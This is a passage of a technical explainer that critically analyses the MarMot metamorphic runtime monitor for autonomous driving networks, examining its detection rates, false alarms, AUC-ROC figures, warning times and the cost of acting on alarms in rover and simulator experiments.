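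Agreement can still be useful evidence. Suppose 1% of a network's outputs are badly wrong, and the score is high for 60% of these and for 5% of the rest. The chance that an output is badly wrong is then about 0.4% given a low score and about 11% given a high one. The 60% and the 5% have to be measured in experiments, because they can't be derived from the relation.

### When only the altered frame is wrong

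The toy network that fails only in dim light steers perfectly on the source frame, yet its score of 0.15 might trigger an alarm. Cho and colleagues found a real case of this kind in GPT-4. Asked whether a description of a man implied that he was performing, the model correctly answered that the description didn't settle the matter. When they paraphrased the description, the model wrongly answered yes.

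Finding an error that occurs only on the altered frame is useful in offline testing, because the developer wants to find faults on any valid input. In a moving car, the prediction on the altered frame is never used to control the car, and an alarm about it could cause a needless stop.

Ayerdi and colleagues reply that a large disagreement on a valid, similar copy still suggests that the network is uncertain. According to Ferreira and colleagues, other monitors that alter their inputs also assume that a network's output on a valid input should withstand small changes to that input.

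The reply holds only if large disagreements are more common when the source output is wrong or soon will be. This is plausible when the altered frame resembles what lies ahead. If the car that steers poorly in dim light is approaching a tunnel, the darkened copy reveals the problem before the car gets there. It is also plausible when one cause affects both frames. In fog, a network might steer correctly from a barely visible lane line, and a little extra darkening could make it lose the line. The source output is right, but slightly thicker fog would make it wrong.

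The reply fails when the network does badly only on the altered frames. A network trained on a circuit with only left-hand bends might handle every real bend well and every flipped one badly. The monitor's disagreement score would then be high even on normal laps, so calibration would raise the threshold. The higher threshold would prevent most of the false alarms, but it would also make the monitor miss many real problems.

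On recordings where the correct steering is known, an engineer can check whether frames with higher disagreement scores tend to have larger errors on the original frame. Kalita and Singh ran a similar test on classifiers, and the result was discouraging. Among images with the same margin, wrong predictions changed hardly more than right ones. Steering networks like DAVE-2 output no margin, so the question remains open for them.

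Comparing several altered copies can also help locate the error. Suppose the source output is +0.20, the darkened and blurred copies give +0.06 and +0.05, and the flipped copy gives −0.04, which corresponds to +0.04 on the original road. The three copies roughly agree, so the source output is most likely to be wrong. If only the darkened copy's output differed, the source output would more likely be right. The copies can share an error, so this comparison can't prove which output is wrong. MarMot doesn't make this comparison because it scores each relation separately against the source output.

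### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and misbehaviour

An alarm could mean that the image is unlike the training data, that the network's output is wrong, or that the car is about to fail. Any of these can happen without the others. A network may steer correctly through light fog that was absent from its training data, or steer wrongly on a clear day because its training labels were wrong. On ice, a car may leave the road even though the steering command was correct.

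Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a classifier's mistakes a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated the detector using the known answers about which images were unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were distorted or altered to fool the classifier. These shares depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in each test.

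The perfect detector also rejected many correct outputs. In one example, brightening a set of small photographs reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that raised an alarm on every brightened photograph would be rejecting a correct label in four out of five cases. The choice of target also changed which of six real monitors looked best.

The triangle inequality connects a metamorphic score to errors in the network's outputs, but no similar bound connects the score to misbehaviour. Some wrong outputs have no effect on the car. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a perception network that labels a tree as a street lamp. They also describe research in which an obstacle detector's mistakes were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. Ayerdi and colleagues count a rover as having left the track only when both front wheels have crossed the line and the camera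 can no longer see the line, so bad steering that puts only one wheel over is not recorded as misbehaviour. MarMot also raised alarms under anomalies that the rover drove through safely.

The effect of a steering error depends on how long it lasts and whether it stays in the same direction. Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 15 metres per second, and its network outputs a curvature of 0.002 per metre instead of zero, a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the error lasts for two seconds, the car covers 30 metres and drifts sideways by about ½ × 0.002 × 30² = 0.9 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide that started in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the edge. If the error switches between left and right on every frame, at 30 frames a second, the car ends up only about 1.5 centimetres off course.

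The average size of the error is the same in both cases. If the outputs on the altered frames were correct, MarMot would also score both cases the same, because it discards the sign of each disagreement before smoothing. The calculation leaves out the network's response to the drift, which could correct the error or make it worse.

Experiments with driving models confirm that average error is a poor guide to how well a model drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models whose predictions were about equally close to the correct steering. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. A brief, large error in a turn can cause a crash but hardly affect the average. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that engineers can't trace how individual prediction errors, which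 may be small, lead to a failure.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results for seven driving systems to compare how far each system's planned path was from a reference path with how well it drove in a simulator where its own commands moved the car. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), although seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate link. The researchers suggest that small deviations can build up into failures because each one changes what the car meets next.

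A different score ignores distance from a reference path and combines collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, progress along the route and comfort. It correlated much better with the simulator's driving score, at 0.90 across eight systems. Progress alone reached 0.83 and avoiding collisions only 0.45, partly because nearly all the systems already did well on collisions. The driving score also rewards completing the route, so these correlations don't measure safety alone. They also compare whole systems, while a monitor has to judge one system from moment to moment.

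A disagreement score may work better if it compares the paths that commands produce rather than the individual commands. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) used simple models of a car's motion to turn predicted steering, throttle and braking into paths. Errors in those paths matched success in the simulator better than errors in steering or acceleration alone. A metamorphic monitor could turn its two series of outputs into paths in the same way, after reversing the signs of those from flipped frames, and measure how far apart the paths end up. In the straight-road example, with correct outputs on the altered frames, the distance would be 0.9 metres for the steady error and 1.5 centimetres for the alternating one. This distance still wouldn't show which of the two paths was right.

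## How many failures the monitor caught in driving experiments

*Metamorphic Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) reports results for MarMot on a small robot, the LeoRover, and on a simulated car steered by DAVE-2. On the LeoRover, the mirror relation raised an alarm before half of the failures from external anomalies and before every failure from a faulty network. The four invariance relations also caught most of the failures from faulty networks, but each missed at least two thirds of the failures from altered camera images.

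### The rover experiments

The LeoRover's driving network reads colour images of 120 × 160 pixels. Ayerdi and colleagues trained it on 10,493 images from the manufacturer and 2,832 of their own, which added sharper curves. In both sets, a person steered the rover by remote control. They then tested the network on two circuits that were not in the training data, and it completed laps of both in normal conditions. Circuit-1 has more and tighter curves than Circuit-2, which has only four curves but also has broken lane lines and an extra line inside the track.

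To make the rover fail, the team first put software filters between the camera and the network. They used 13 filters from a standard set of 19 because the others ran too slowly on a moving rover. (Their printed list has 14 names, but 13 fits the number of recordings.) The filters include several kinds of noise and blur, fog, JPEG compression and changes in brightness. Each run began with about 20 seconds of normal driving, then a filter came on and stayed on until the rover left the track. The team made two recordings at each of two strengths per filter, for a total of 52 recordings per circuit.

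Seven physical disturbances changed the rover's surroundings instead of its images. Most were extreme and sent the rover off the track even faster than the filters did. They produced only nine recordings per circuit.

For internal anomalies, the team trained networks with deliberate mistakes, a method called mutation testing. They used three mistakes modelled on real ones, each in two versions:

- a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times too high or too low
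- noise in 15% or 25% of the pixels of the training images
- random steering angles on 15% or 20% of the training images

Training is partly random, so the researchers trained ten networks for each of the six versions. They recorded five failures per version on each circuit, all in normal conditions.

The table gives the number of recordings and their average length at ten frames a second.

| Recordings | Circuit-1 | Circuit-2 |
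|---|---|---|
| Normal laps | 37, averaging 36 s | 35, averaging 24 s |
| Image corruption | 52, averaging 27 s | 52, averaging 25 s |
| Physical disturbance | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty network | 30, averaging 44 s | 30, averaging 22 s |

Ayerdi and colleagues used seven of the normal laps on Circuit-1 to set the alarm thresholds, which left 30 for testing. They write that they tested on all 35 normal laps of Circuit-2, but their results for that circuit also add up to 30.

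### The simulated car

The DAVE-2 recordings come from an earlier project that used Udacity's simulator. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) uses recordings from the same project and describes them in more detail. The car cruises at a constant 30 miles an hour, and its network learned to drive in sunshine. In 51 laps, the network meets unfamiliar conditions. Thirty of these laps have moderate rain, fog or snow, and 21 have more extreme weather, darkness or both. In other recordings, a faulty network drives in sunshine.

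Altogether, Grewal and colleagues count 265 failures in just over 70 simulations. One simulation can include several failures because the simulator puts the car back in a safe position after each crash and lets it carry on. Stocco and colleagues set it up this way in their work on SelfOracle.

Two differences from the rover tests affect how hard the monitor's task is. The bad weather is present from the first frame, whereas the rover's filters come on suddenly. Ayerdi and colleagues also thought the weather looked subtler than either the filters or the physical disturbances on the rover.

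### What counted as a detection

Each rover recording counts once. If the rover leaves the track, the recording counts as a detection if the monitor raised at least one alarm beforehand, and as a miss otherwise. A normal lap with any alarms counts as one false alarm, regardless of how many there are. Ayerdi and colleagues reason that the first alarm would trigger a response, so later alarms would make no difference.

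The rule counts an alarm as a detection even if it comes one frame before the rover leaves the track, too late to stop the rover. As written, the rule also counts alarms during the 20 normal seconds before a filter comes on, when there is nothing yet to detect. On Circuit-2, the mirror relation raised an alarm on three of 30 normal laps, which last 24 seconds on average. At that rate, it would raise a false alarm during the normal part of about four of the 52 recordings, which could account for a few of its 34 detections there. On Circuit-1, it raised no alarms on normal laps, so false alarms probably made little difference.

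Researchers who detect anomalies in other kinds of time series have had trouble with similar rules. *Merlion* (2021), a software library for such data, includes a measure that counts one detection if the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch. An older rule counted every point in the stretch as correctly flagged if the detector flagged any of them. That rule favours long anomalies, and it gave near-perfect results to detectors that assign random scores, as Lyu recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). MarMot's evaluation avoids the worst of this problem because a single alarm during a normal lap also counts as a false alarm for that lap.

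Longer recordings still give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. On Circuit-1, a monitor that raised an alarm at random on one frame in a thousand would catch, by chance, 36% of the failures from faulty networks, whose recordings average 445 frames, but only 24% of those from image corruption, whose recordings average 268. It would also raise an alarm on 30% of the normal laps. These three figures differ only because the recordings differ in length.

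Grewal and colleagues count more strictly. They score a monitor separately for windows at one, two and three seconds before each failure, and an alarm counts only if it falls within the window. The window can greatly change the result. For example, SelfOracle's detection rate on faulty networks fell from 82% at one second to 41% at three.

### Detection rates

The table gives the share of failures that each relation caught on the rover, with the number of recordings in brackets. Despite its name, the contrast relation mutes the colours.

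| Relation | Image corruption, Circuit-1 | Image corruption, Circuit-2 | Faulty network, Circuit-1 | Faulty network, Circuit-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce brightness | 15% (8 of 52) | 33% (17 of 52) | 83% (25 of 30) | 83% (25 of 30) |
| Increase contrast | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 52) | 77% (23 of 30) | 77% (23 of 30) |
| Add noise | 6% (3 of 52) | 8% (4 of 52) | 83% (25 of 30) | 83% (25 of 30) |
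| Blur | 4% (2 of 52) | 12% (6 of 52) | 83% (25 of 30) | 83% (25 of 30) |
| Horizontal flip (mirror) | 35% (18 of 52) | 65% (34 of 52) | 100% (30 of 30) | 100% (30 of 30) |

For physical disturbances, the mirror relation caught four of nine failures (44%) on Circuit-1 and five of nine (56%) on Circuit-2, a difference of one recording.

When Ayerdi and colleagues first published the rover results, they reported that the monitor caught 35–65% of external anomalies and 77–100% of internal ones. These ranges aren't comparable because the internal range covers all five relations, while the external range covers only the mirror relation on the two circuits. For all five relations, the external range would be 4–65%.

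All of these rates are uncertain because the samples are small. If the recordings were independent, the mirror relation's 95% confidence intervals for image corruption would be roughly 23–48% on one circuit and 52–77% on the other. For four out of nine physical disturbances, the interval would be 19–73%. Even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 88%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the recordings come in groups that share either the same filter and strength or the same training mistake.

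On the simulated car, the mirror relation again caught the most failures from external anomalies (54%), while the contrast relation caught the most from faulty networks (88%). Both relations raised false alarms on two of the only ten normal recordings. The contrast relation's F1 score, which combines its detection rate with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 93%. With an 88% detection rate and two false alarms, that score is possible only if the test included at least 70 failures from faulty networks.

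### The five missed recordings

The brightness, noise and blur relations each missed five of the 30 recordings of faulty networks on both circuits. Each version of a training mistake had five recordings, so these relations may have missed one version completely.

The AUC-ROC values support this guess. For most combinations of invariance relation and circuit, the value is 0.833, or 25/30, which requires 25 recordings to score above every normal lap and the other five to score below every normal lap. The networks in those five recordings must have been unusually consistent, because if the recordings had fallen only a little short of the threshold, some would have outscored some of the normal laps and the AUC-ROC would be higher.

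A network that gives almost the same steering output for every frame would produce this pattern. Like the earlier example of a network that always steers slightly to the right, it would pass the invariance relations and fail the mirror relation, which caught all 30 recordings. A badly chosen learning rate can produce such a network, but the counts aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

### Perfect precision with a poor AUC-ROC

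The AUC-ROC values below show how well each relation's scores separated the failures from the normal laps at all possible thresholds.

| Relation | Image corruption, Circuit-1 | Image corruption, Circuit-2 | Faulty network, Circuit-1 | Faulty network, Circuit-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce brightness | 0.439 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Increase contrast | 0.248 | 0.699 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Add noise | 0.346 | 0.821 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
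| Blur | 0.392 | 0.775 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Horizontal flip (mirror) | 0.546 | 0.776 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In simulation, the contrast relation reached 0.938 on faulty networks.

For image corruption on Circuit-1, four of the five relations had an AUC-ROC worse than guessing. Yet all five had a precision of 100%, meaning every alarm they raised was correct. For example, the brightness relation's threshold was higher than the score of any normal lap, so the eight recordings that crossed it were all failures. Another 44 failures stayed below the threshold, which affects the AUC-ROC but not the precision.

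Pairing each of the 52 failures with each of the 30 normal laps gives 1,560 pairs. An AUC-ROC of 0.439 means that the failure scored higher in about 685 of them. The eight detected failures each outscored all 30 normal laps, which accounts for 240 of those pairs. The 44 missed failures therefore scored higher in only about 445 of their 1,320 pairs, or 34%. For the mirror relation, the same calculation gives 31%. Lowering the threshold to catch more failures would therefore tend to raise the false alarm rate faster than the detection rate.

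Precision also depends on the proportion of recordings that contain failures. On Circuit-2, the mirror relation raised 34 correct alarms and three false ones, a precision of 92%. If there were a thousand normal laps for every failure, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision below 1%.

### Why scores on Circuit-1 were so low

Random guessing would give an AUC-ROC of about 0.5. A value of 0.248 is too far below that to be chance, so something made the scores generally lower in the failures than on the normal laps.

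One likely cause is the length of the recordings. A normal lap of Circuit-1 lasts 36 seconds, while the average recording with image corruption lasts 27 seconds, about three quarters of a lap. If the bend where the predictions disagree most in normal driving comes late in the lap, many of the failure recordings end before reaching it, while every normal recording includes it.

Recording length matters even without such a bend. If the scores were pure noise, every frame would be equally likely to have the highest one. In a pair of one 268-frame failure and one 363-frame normal lap, the highest score would then fall in the failure with a probability of 268/(268 + 363), or 0.42. For Circuit-1, 0.42 is a fairer baseline than 0.5, which puts the brightness relation at about the level of guessing and the mirror relation somewhat above it. On Circuit-2, failure and normal-lap recordings are almost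 equally long, so the baseline is 0.51. Comparing each failure with the same stretch of a normal lap would remove the problem.

The length alone doesn't explain 0.248. Some of the filters may also have made the network's output more consistent. If an image is so noisy or washed out that the network can't detect the tape, the network may give nearly the same output for every frame, so muting the colours hardly changes it.

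Ayerdi and colleagues also suggest that external anomalies were harder to catch than faulty networks because the rover left the track so soon after the filter came on, in about seven seconds on Circuit-1 and five on Circuit-2. This can't explain the difference between the circuits, since the monitor did better on Circuit-2, where it had less time. They speculate that the broken lines and the extra line on Circuit-2 made the driving more erratic, which made the effects of the filters easier to notice. The length of the recordings could also account for part of the difference between the circuits.

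### Choosing the best relation afterwards

The most favourable figures, 65% and 100%, come from the best of five relations, and the 65% also comes from the better of two circuits. The best of several results is usually partly lucky. Lyu measured this effect with detectors that score time series at random. Under measures in the same family as the AUC-ROC, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 5% of the series. The best of about ten random attempts came that close on a quarter of the series.

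On the rover, the mirror relation had the highest detection rate for both image corruption and faulty networks on both circuits, which is too consistent to be luck. But the ranking did not hold for another vehicle. The contrast relation, which had the lowest or nearly the lowest detection rate in every column of the rover's table, did best on the faulty networks in simulation.

Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that the mirror relation alone is enough for the rover, and recommend combining the contrast and noise relations for DAVE-2. They made these choices after seeing the results. To choose a relation for a new car, a designer would need recordings of that car failing, and then a separate set of recordings to test how well the relation works.

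### What an alarm about a faulty network means

A filter comes on at a known moment, so an alarm soon afterwards is a response to that change, whereas a faulty network is faulty from the first frame. On Circuit-1, the recordings with faulty networks last 44 seconds on average, longer than a normal lap. If the monitor raises an alarm in the first few seconds, it has probably detected a faulty network rather than predicted that the rover will leave the track at a particular bend half a minute later. The alarm still counts as a detection of that event.

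Recognising a bad network is useful, but an engineer could do it before the vehicle drives by itself, by comparing the network's steering angles with the correct ones from recordings of human driving. A network trained on random angles would probably show larger errors. The monitor has the advantage of not needing human steering angles.

The monitor's thresholds also came from laps driven by the sound network, which the faulty networks then replaced. That advantage might not exist in practice, because a manufacturer who doesn't know about a fault would calibrate the monitor on the faulty network itself. Some of the faulty networks probably completed a lap before failing, and such laps would look like suitable calibration data. The threshold would then be 10% above the faulty network's own usual level of disagreement, so the monitor would raise an alarm only if the disagreement got worse.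 The 100% therefore applies best to faults that appear after calibration, such as a bad software update on a car that keeps its old thresholds.

### Telling failures from disturbances that the car survives

Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded drives in which the rover stayed on the track despite a filter, a physical disturbance or a fault in the network, and measured how well the scores separated these drives from the failures. This is a harder test than comparing failures with normal laps, which can't show whether a monitor predicts failure or only detects unusual conditions.

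The mirror relation separated the faulty networks perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of 1.000 on both circuits. This is better evidence than the 100% detection rate because it suggests that the score reflects how badly a network drives, not just whether it has a fault. The result doesn't indicate when the rover will leave the track.

For image corruption, the mirror relation reached 0.864 on Circuit-2, the highest of the five relations, but only 0.396 on Circuit-1. The noise relation was the best on Circuit-1, with 0.599.

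Physical disturbances are the closest to what a car would meet on a road. On these, the mirror relation scored 0.537 and 0.549, hardly better than guessing, and the noise relation scored 0.846 on Circuit-1 but 0.481 on Circuit-2. With nine failures per circuit, one recording can shift these values by up to 0.11, so no single value means much by itself. The rover experiments provide little evidence that the monitor can distinguish dangerous physical disturbances from harmless ones.

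### No alarm ever stopped a car

Ayerdi and colleagues recorded the drives and then ran all the monitors on the recordings, so every monitor processed the same frames and the alarms had no effect on the rover.

The recordings are still better evidence than a test on a fixed set of road images. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish offline tests, in which a network's outputs don't control the car, from online tests, in which they move the car and so determine what it sees next. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) reports that the Udacity network Chauffeur strayed too far from the centre of its lane in 72 of 90 simulated scenarios, but its average error in offline tests gave a warning in only 15 of those 72. The rover's monitor ran offline, but its network steered the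 rover in every recording, so small errors could build up as they would on a road.

The recordings can't show how many failures the alarms would have prevented. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested this with a different kind of monitor in the CARLA simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and a detector has to find the person in time for the car to brake. The monitor checks the contrast of each image and looks for detection boxes that appear suddenly. The team ran the scene 53 times with various image faults.

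The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and rejected a correct output on only 6.5% of the frames. Guerin and colleagues then let each alarm stop the car. Without the monitor, about 15% of runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, but it also cut driving time by 80%, mainly because the first alarm ended the run, whether or not there was any danger.

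*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same measures to a vision system for landing. Several monitors combined correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, but they reduced availability by about 0.3 on a scale where 1 would mean losing the system's normal function completely. None of these monitors is metamorphic, so the figures can't be used to predict MarMot's results, but they show why a detection rate from recordings can't be treated as the share of accidents prevented. Measuring that share for MarMot would require letting its alarms slow or stop the rover, which Ayerdi and colleagues list as future work.

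## False alarms, warning time and computing cost

In normal driving on the LeoRover, four of the five relations never raised an alarm. The mirror relation raised none on Circuit-1 but flagged three laps of Circuit-2. Ayerdi and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 10%, though three of the 35 laps they list would be 8.6%.

### False alarms in normal driving

A rate per lap is hard to interpret because the laps are short. The 35 laps of Circuit-2 contain 8,320 frames, or about 14 minutes of driving. Three alarms in 14 minutes is one every four and a half minutes, or 13 an hour. At top speed, the rover would have covered 333 metres in that time. There may have been more than three alarms, because a lap with several alarms counts only once.

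There were no false alarms on Circuit-1, but the data cover only about 18 minutes. A monitor that averaged one false alarm every six minutes would still have a 5% chance of raising none in that time, so the data can't rule out a rate that high.

The three false alarms all occurred on Circuit-2, even though the threshold came from the sharper turns of Circuit-1 and should have left a wide margin. Circuit-2's broken lines and the extra line inside the track may have disturbed the network, especially in flipped images, where the extra line appears on the other side. The pattern could also be chance, since three alarms placed at random among all the normal test laps would land on the same circuit about 24% of the time.

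Setting a separate threshold with seven laps of Circuit-2 might not have helped much. Without the 10% margin, the lowest limit that seven laps can guarantee on the false alarm rate is 12.5%, and the observed rate is below that. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which describes a failure monitor for robots, reports the same difficulty. The real robot had only five calibration runs, too few to set a 10% threshold, so the researchers aimed for 50% and reported no false alarm rate for it. Carrying a threshold over to new conditions is also common in robotics. According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, researchers usually calibrate on familiar tasks and then test on unfamiliar ones, although the guarantee then holds only approximately.

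For the simulated car, the false alarm rates were 0% for noise, 10% each for brightness and blur, and 20% each for contrast and the mirror relation. There were only ten normal cases, so each alarm adds ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for two alarms in ten cases is about 3% to 56%.

All ten cases come from one recording of 16,542 frames. Ayerdi and colleagues use a rate of 30 frames a second when they discuss warning time, which would make the recording about nine minutes long, but elsewhere they give 10 frames a second, which would make it about 28 minutes. The recording was also part of DAVE-2's training data. Networks are usually most reliable on images they were trained on, so false alarms could be more frequent on a new drive.

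### Alarms when the rover stays on the track

The table compares how often the mirror relation raised an alarm in the failures and in the harmless recordings, where the rover stayed on the track despite a milder filter, disturbance or training mistake.

| Cause | Circuit | Harmless recordings with an alarm | Failures with an alarm | Total length of harmless recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | 1 | 13 of 26 (50%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 min |
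| Image corruption | 2 | 2 of 26 (8%) | 34 of 52 (65%) | 6 min |
| Physical disturbance | 1 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 min |
| Physical disturbance | 2 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 min |
| Faulty network | 1 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 46 min |
| Faulty network | 2 | 7 of 30 (23%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 34 min |

For image corruption on Circuit-1, alarms were more common when the rover stayed on the track than when it left. If harmless and harmful corruption were equally likely, the chance of failure given an alarm would be 41%, below the 50% base rate.

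One possible reason is that the monitor had more time to raise an alarm in the harmless recordings. These last 20 seconds on average, whereas the rover left the track about seven seconds after a harsher filter came on. If the milder filters were on throughout, the monitor processed nearly three times as many corrupted frames. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor also had more time in the harmless recordings on Circuit-2 and raised few alarms there.

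Recording length matters for the faulty networks too. On Circuit-2, the mirror relation flagged 23% of the harmless recordings and 10% of normal laps, but the recordings last 67 seconds on average and the laps only 24. Measured by time, the rates were practically the same, with one flagged recording per 4.8 minutes of driving with a mildly faulty network and one flagged lap per 4.6 minutes with the sound one. On Circuit-1, the rate clearly increased, from no flagged laps in 18 minutes of normal driving to 16 flagged recordings in 46 minutes with faulty networks.

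The brightness relation raised an alarm in 23% of the harmless recordings of faulty networks on both circuits. The contrast and noise relations did so in at most 7%, yet they caught 77% and 83% of the failures from faulty networks. Where needless stops are a serious problem, either might be a better choice than the mirror relation, which catches every such failure but raises many more false alarms.

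Some of these alarms are not mistakes in the ordinary sense. Ayerdi and colleagues chose the milder anomalies to bring the rover close to failing, and a lap counts as safe even if one front wheel crosses the line. Slowing down might be sensible then, but an emergency stop would probably be excessive.

### Perfect ranking, poor threshold

The mirror relation raised an alarm in 53% of the harmless recordings of faulty networks on Circuit-1, yet its AUC-ROC for separating harmless recordings from failures was 1.000 on both circuits. This is possible because AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the false alarm rate also depends on the alarm threshold.

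Suppose six harmless drives have peak scores of 0.22, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.48, and four failures have peaks of 0.62, 0.70, 0.85 and 1.10. Every failure scores higher than every harmless drive, so the AUC-ROC is 1. With a threshold of 0.33, the monitor catches all four failures but raises an alarm on three harmless drives. Any threshold between 0.48 and 0.62 would separate the two groups completely.

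The rover's threshold was too low for this purpose because it came from laps driven by the fault-free network. Predictions on original and altered frames differ more for mildly faulty networks than for the fault-free one, and more still for badly faulty ones, so many harmless drives exceed a threshold set just above the fault-free network's scores. The perfect ranking is more impressive because the harmless recordings are two to three times as long as the failures. They had more chances to produce a high peak, but none reached the lowest peak among the failures.

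Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that, with the right thresholds, MarMot is the best of the monitors they tested at distinguishing harmful anomalies from harmless ones. For faulty networks, a suitable threshold clearly exists, but a designer would need recordings of failures to find it, and the current method works without them. For image corruption on Circuit-1, the mirror relation's AUC-ROC was 0.396, so no threshold would separate harmful from harmless anomalies well.

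A threshold that suits one kind of anomaly can also be wrong for another. Raising the threshold would remove false alarms from mildly faulty networks, but it could only increase the number of failures missed. The mirror relation already misses 35% of the failures from image corruption on Circuit-2 and 65% on Circuit-1. Widening the margin from 10% to 20% would raise the threshold by 9%, but Ayerdi and colleagues don't report how many false alarms this would prevent or how many failures the monitor would miss.

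A monitor could instead adjust its threshold as it gains experience. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* tested this on simulated robots. When the monitor updated its threshold after every run, including failures, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of the failing runs. When it updated only after successful runs, it flagged 94% of the failing runs, with a false alarm rate of 8.2%. Including the high scores from failures had evidently raised the threshold.

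A car could apply the same rule by learning the threshold only from trips on which it stayed in its lane. But trips driven by a mildly faulty network would gradually raise the threshold until the monitor no longer flagged the fault.

### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is useful only if the car or its driver has time to respond. The rover left the track five to seven seconds after a filter came on, which is an upper limit on the warning time because the monitor also needs time to detect the problem. With faulty networks, the limit is about 40 seconds on Circuit-1 and 20 on Circuit-2.

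Smoothing uses up some of that time. Suppose the raw score is steady at 0.03 and the alarm threshold is 0.33, as in the earlier example. If the raw score jumps to 0.15 and stays there, the smoothed score passes the threshold after four frames, or 0.4 seconds. If the raw score rises only to 0.12, the smoothed score takes eight frames to pass the threshold.

Ayerdi and colleagues measured the effect of delays by counting only alarms that came at least a given number of frames before the rover left the track. They report the AUC-PRC, the area under a curve of precision against detection rate. A high value means the monitor can catch many failures while most of its alarms are correct.

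- **Image corruption:** the results fell sharply when the alarm had to come one or two seconds early.
- **Physical disturbances:** the results also fell quickly and reached zero at about six seconds, because in many recordings the disturbance had not yet begun.
- **Faulty networks:** MarMot's results hardly changed, even when the alarm had to come four seconds early.

In the simulator, where bad weather is present from the start, results for the brightness, contrast and noise relations began to fall faster than the others at about two seconds. Results for the mirror relation fell less.

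The good result for faulty networks is partly due to the test design, because the fault is present from the first frame and even an alarm at the start of the drive counts.

How much warning people need depends on the driver and the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars, and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Designers can't rely on the average, because a substantial minority of drivers take much longer.

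Drivers also need time to act once they have control. The studies in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds between the request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Liang and colleagues calculated that these recommendations leave an average of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, for a total of nearly 9 seconds. The rover left the track sooner than that after a filter came on, so even an alarm on the first corrupted frame would have come too late by this standard.

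The rover's times don't carry over directly to a car, which is much faster and drives in a wider lane. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-track tests of two production cars with Level 2 systems. On bends taken at 90 to 120 km/h, lane-departure warnings came only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the cars left the lane. A metamorphic monitor that reliably gave two seconds' warning would be a clear improvement, but the rover's results for image corruption had already fallen sharply at two seconds.

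Li, Zhou and colleagues estimate that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds of warning to take over steering. This figure is rough because they added the shortest lane-departure times to an average from separate tests with obstacles. The drivers in those tests were experienced, knew about the tests and took over shortly before a collision. Ordinary drivers would probably need longer.

Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. They could also ignore an alarm about a faulty network if the car then drove normally for another half a minute.

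If the car responds by itself, it doesn't have to wait for a driver, but it still needs time to stop. From 30 miles an hour, the speed of the simulated car, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes about 4.5 seconds and 30 metres. The car has to keep steering while it brakes, possibly with the network that caused the alarm.

### When it pays to act on an alarm

Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how common failures are and what each response costs. Let p be the share of trips that would end in failure, d the share of those failures that the alarms prevent, and f the false alarm rate. If preventing a failure is worth B and a needless stop costs C, acting on alarms pays when

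f < (p / (1 − p)) × d × (B / C).

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derived a more detailed formula of this kind for robot arms. After an alarm, the robot abandons its attempt, resets and starts again. Stopping a failing attempt early saves time, while a false alarm wastes a reset and an attempt that would have succeeded. In their main experiments, the highest tolerable false alarm rate was only 2.0–3.3%, even for an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at once. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false alarm rate, made the average task less efficient than never intervening.

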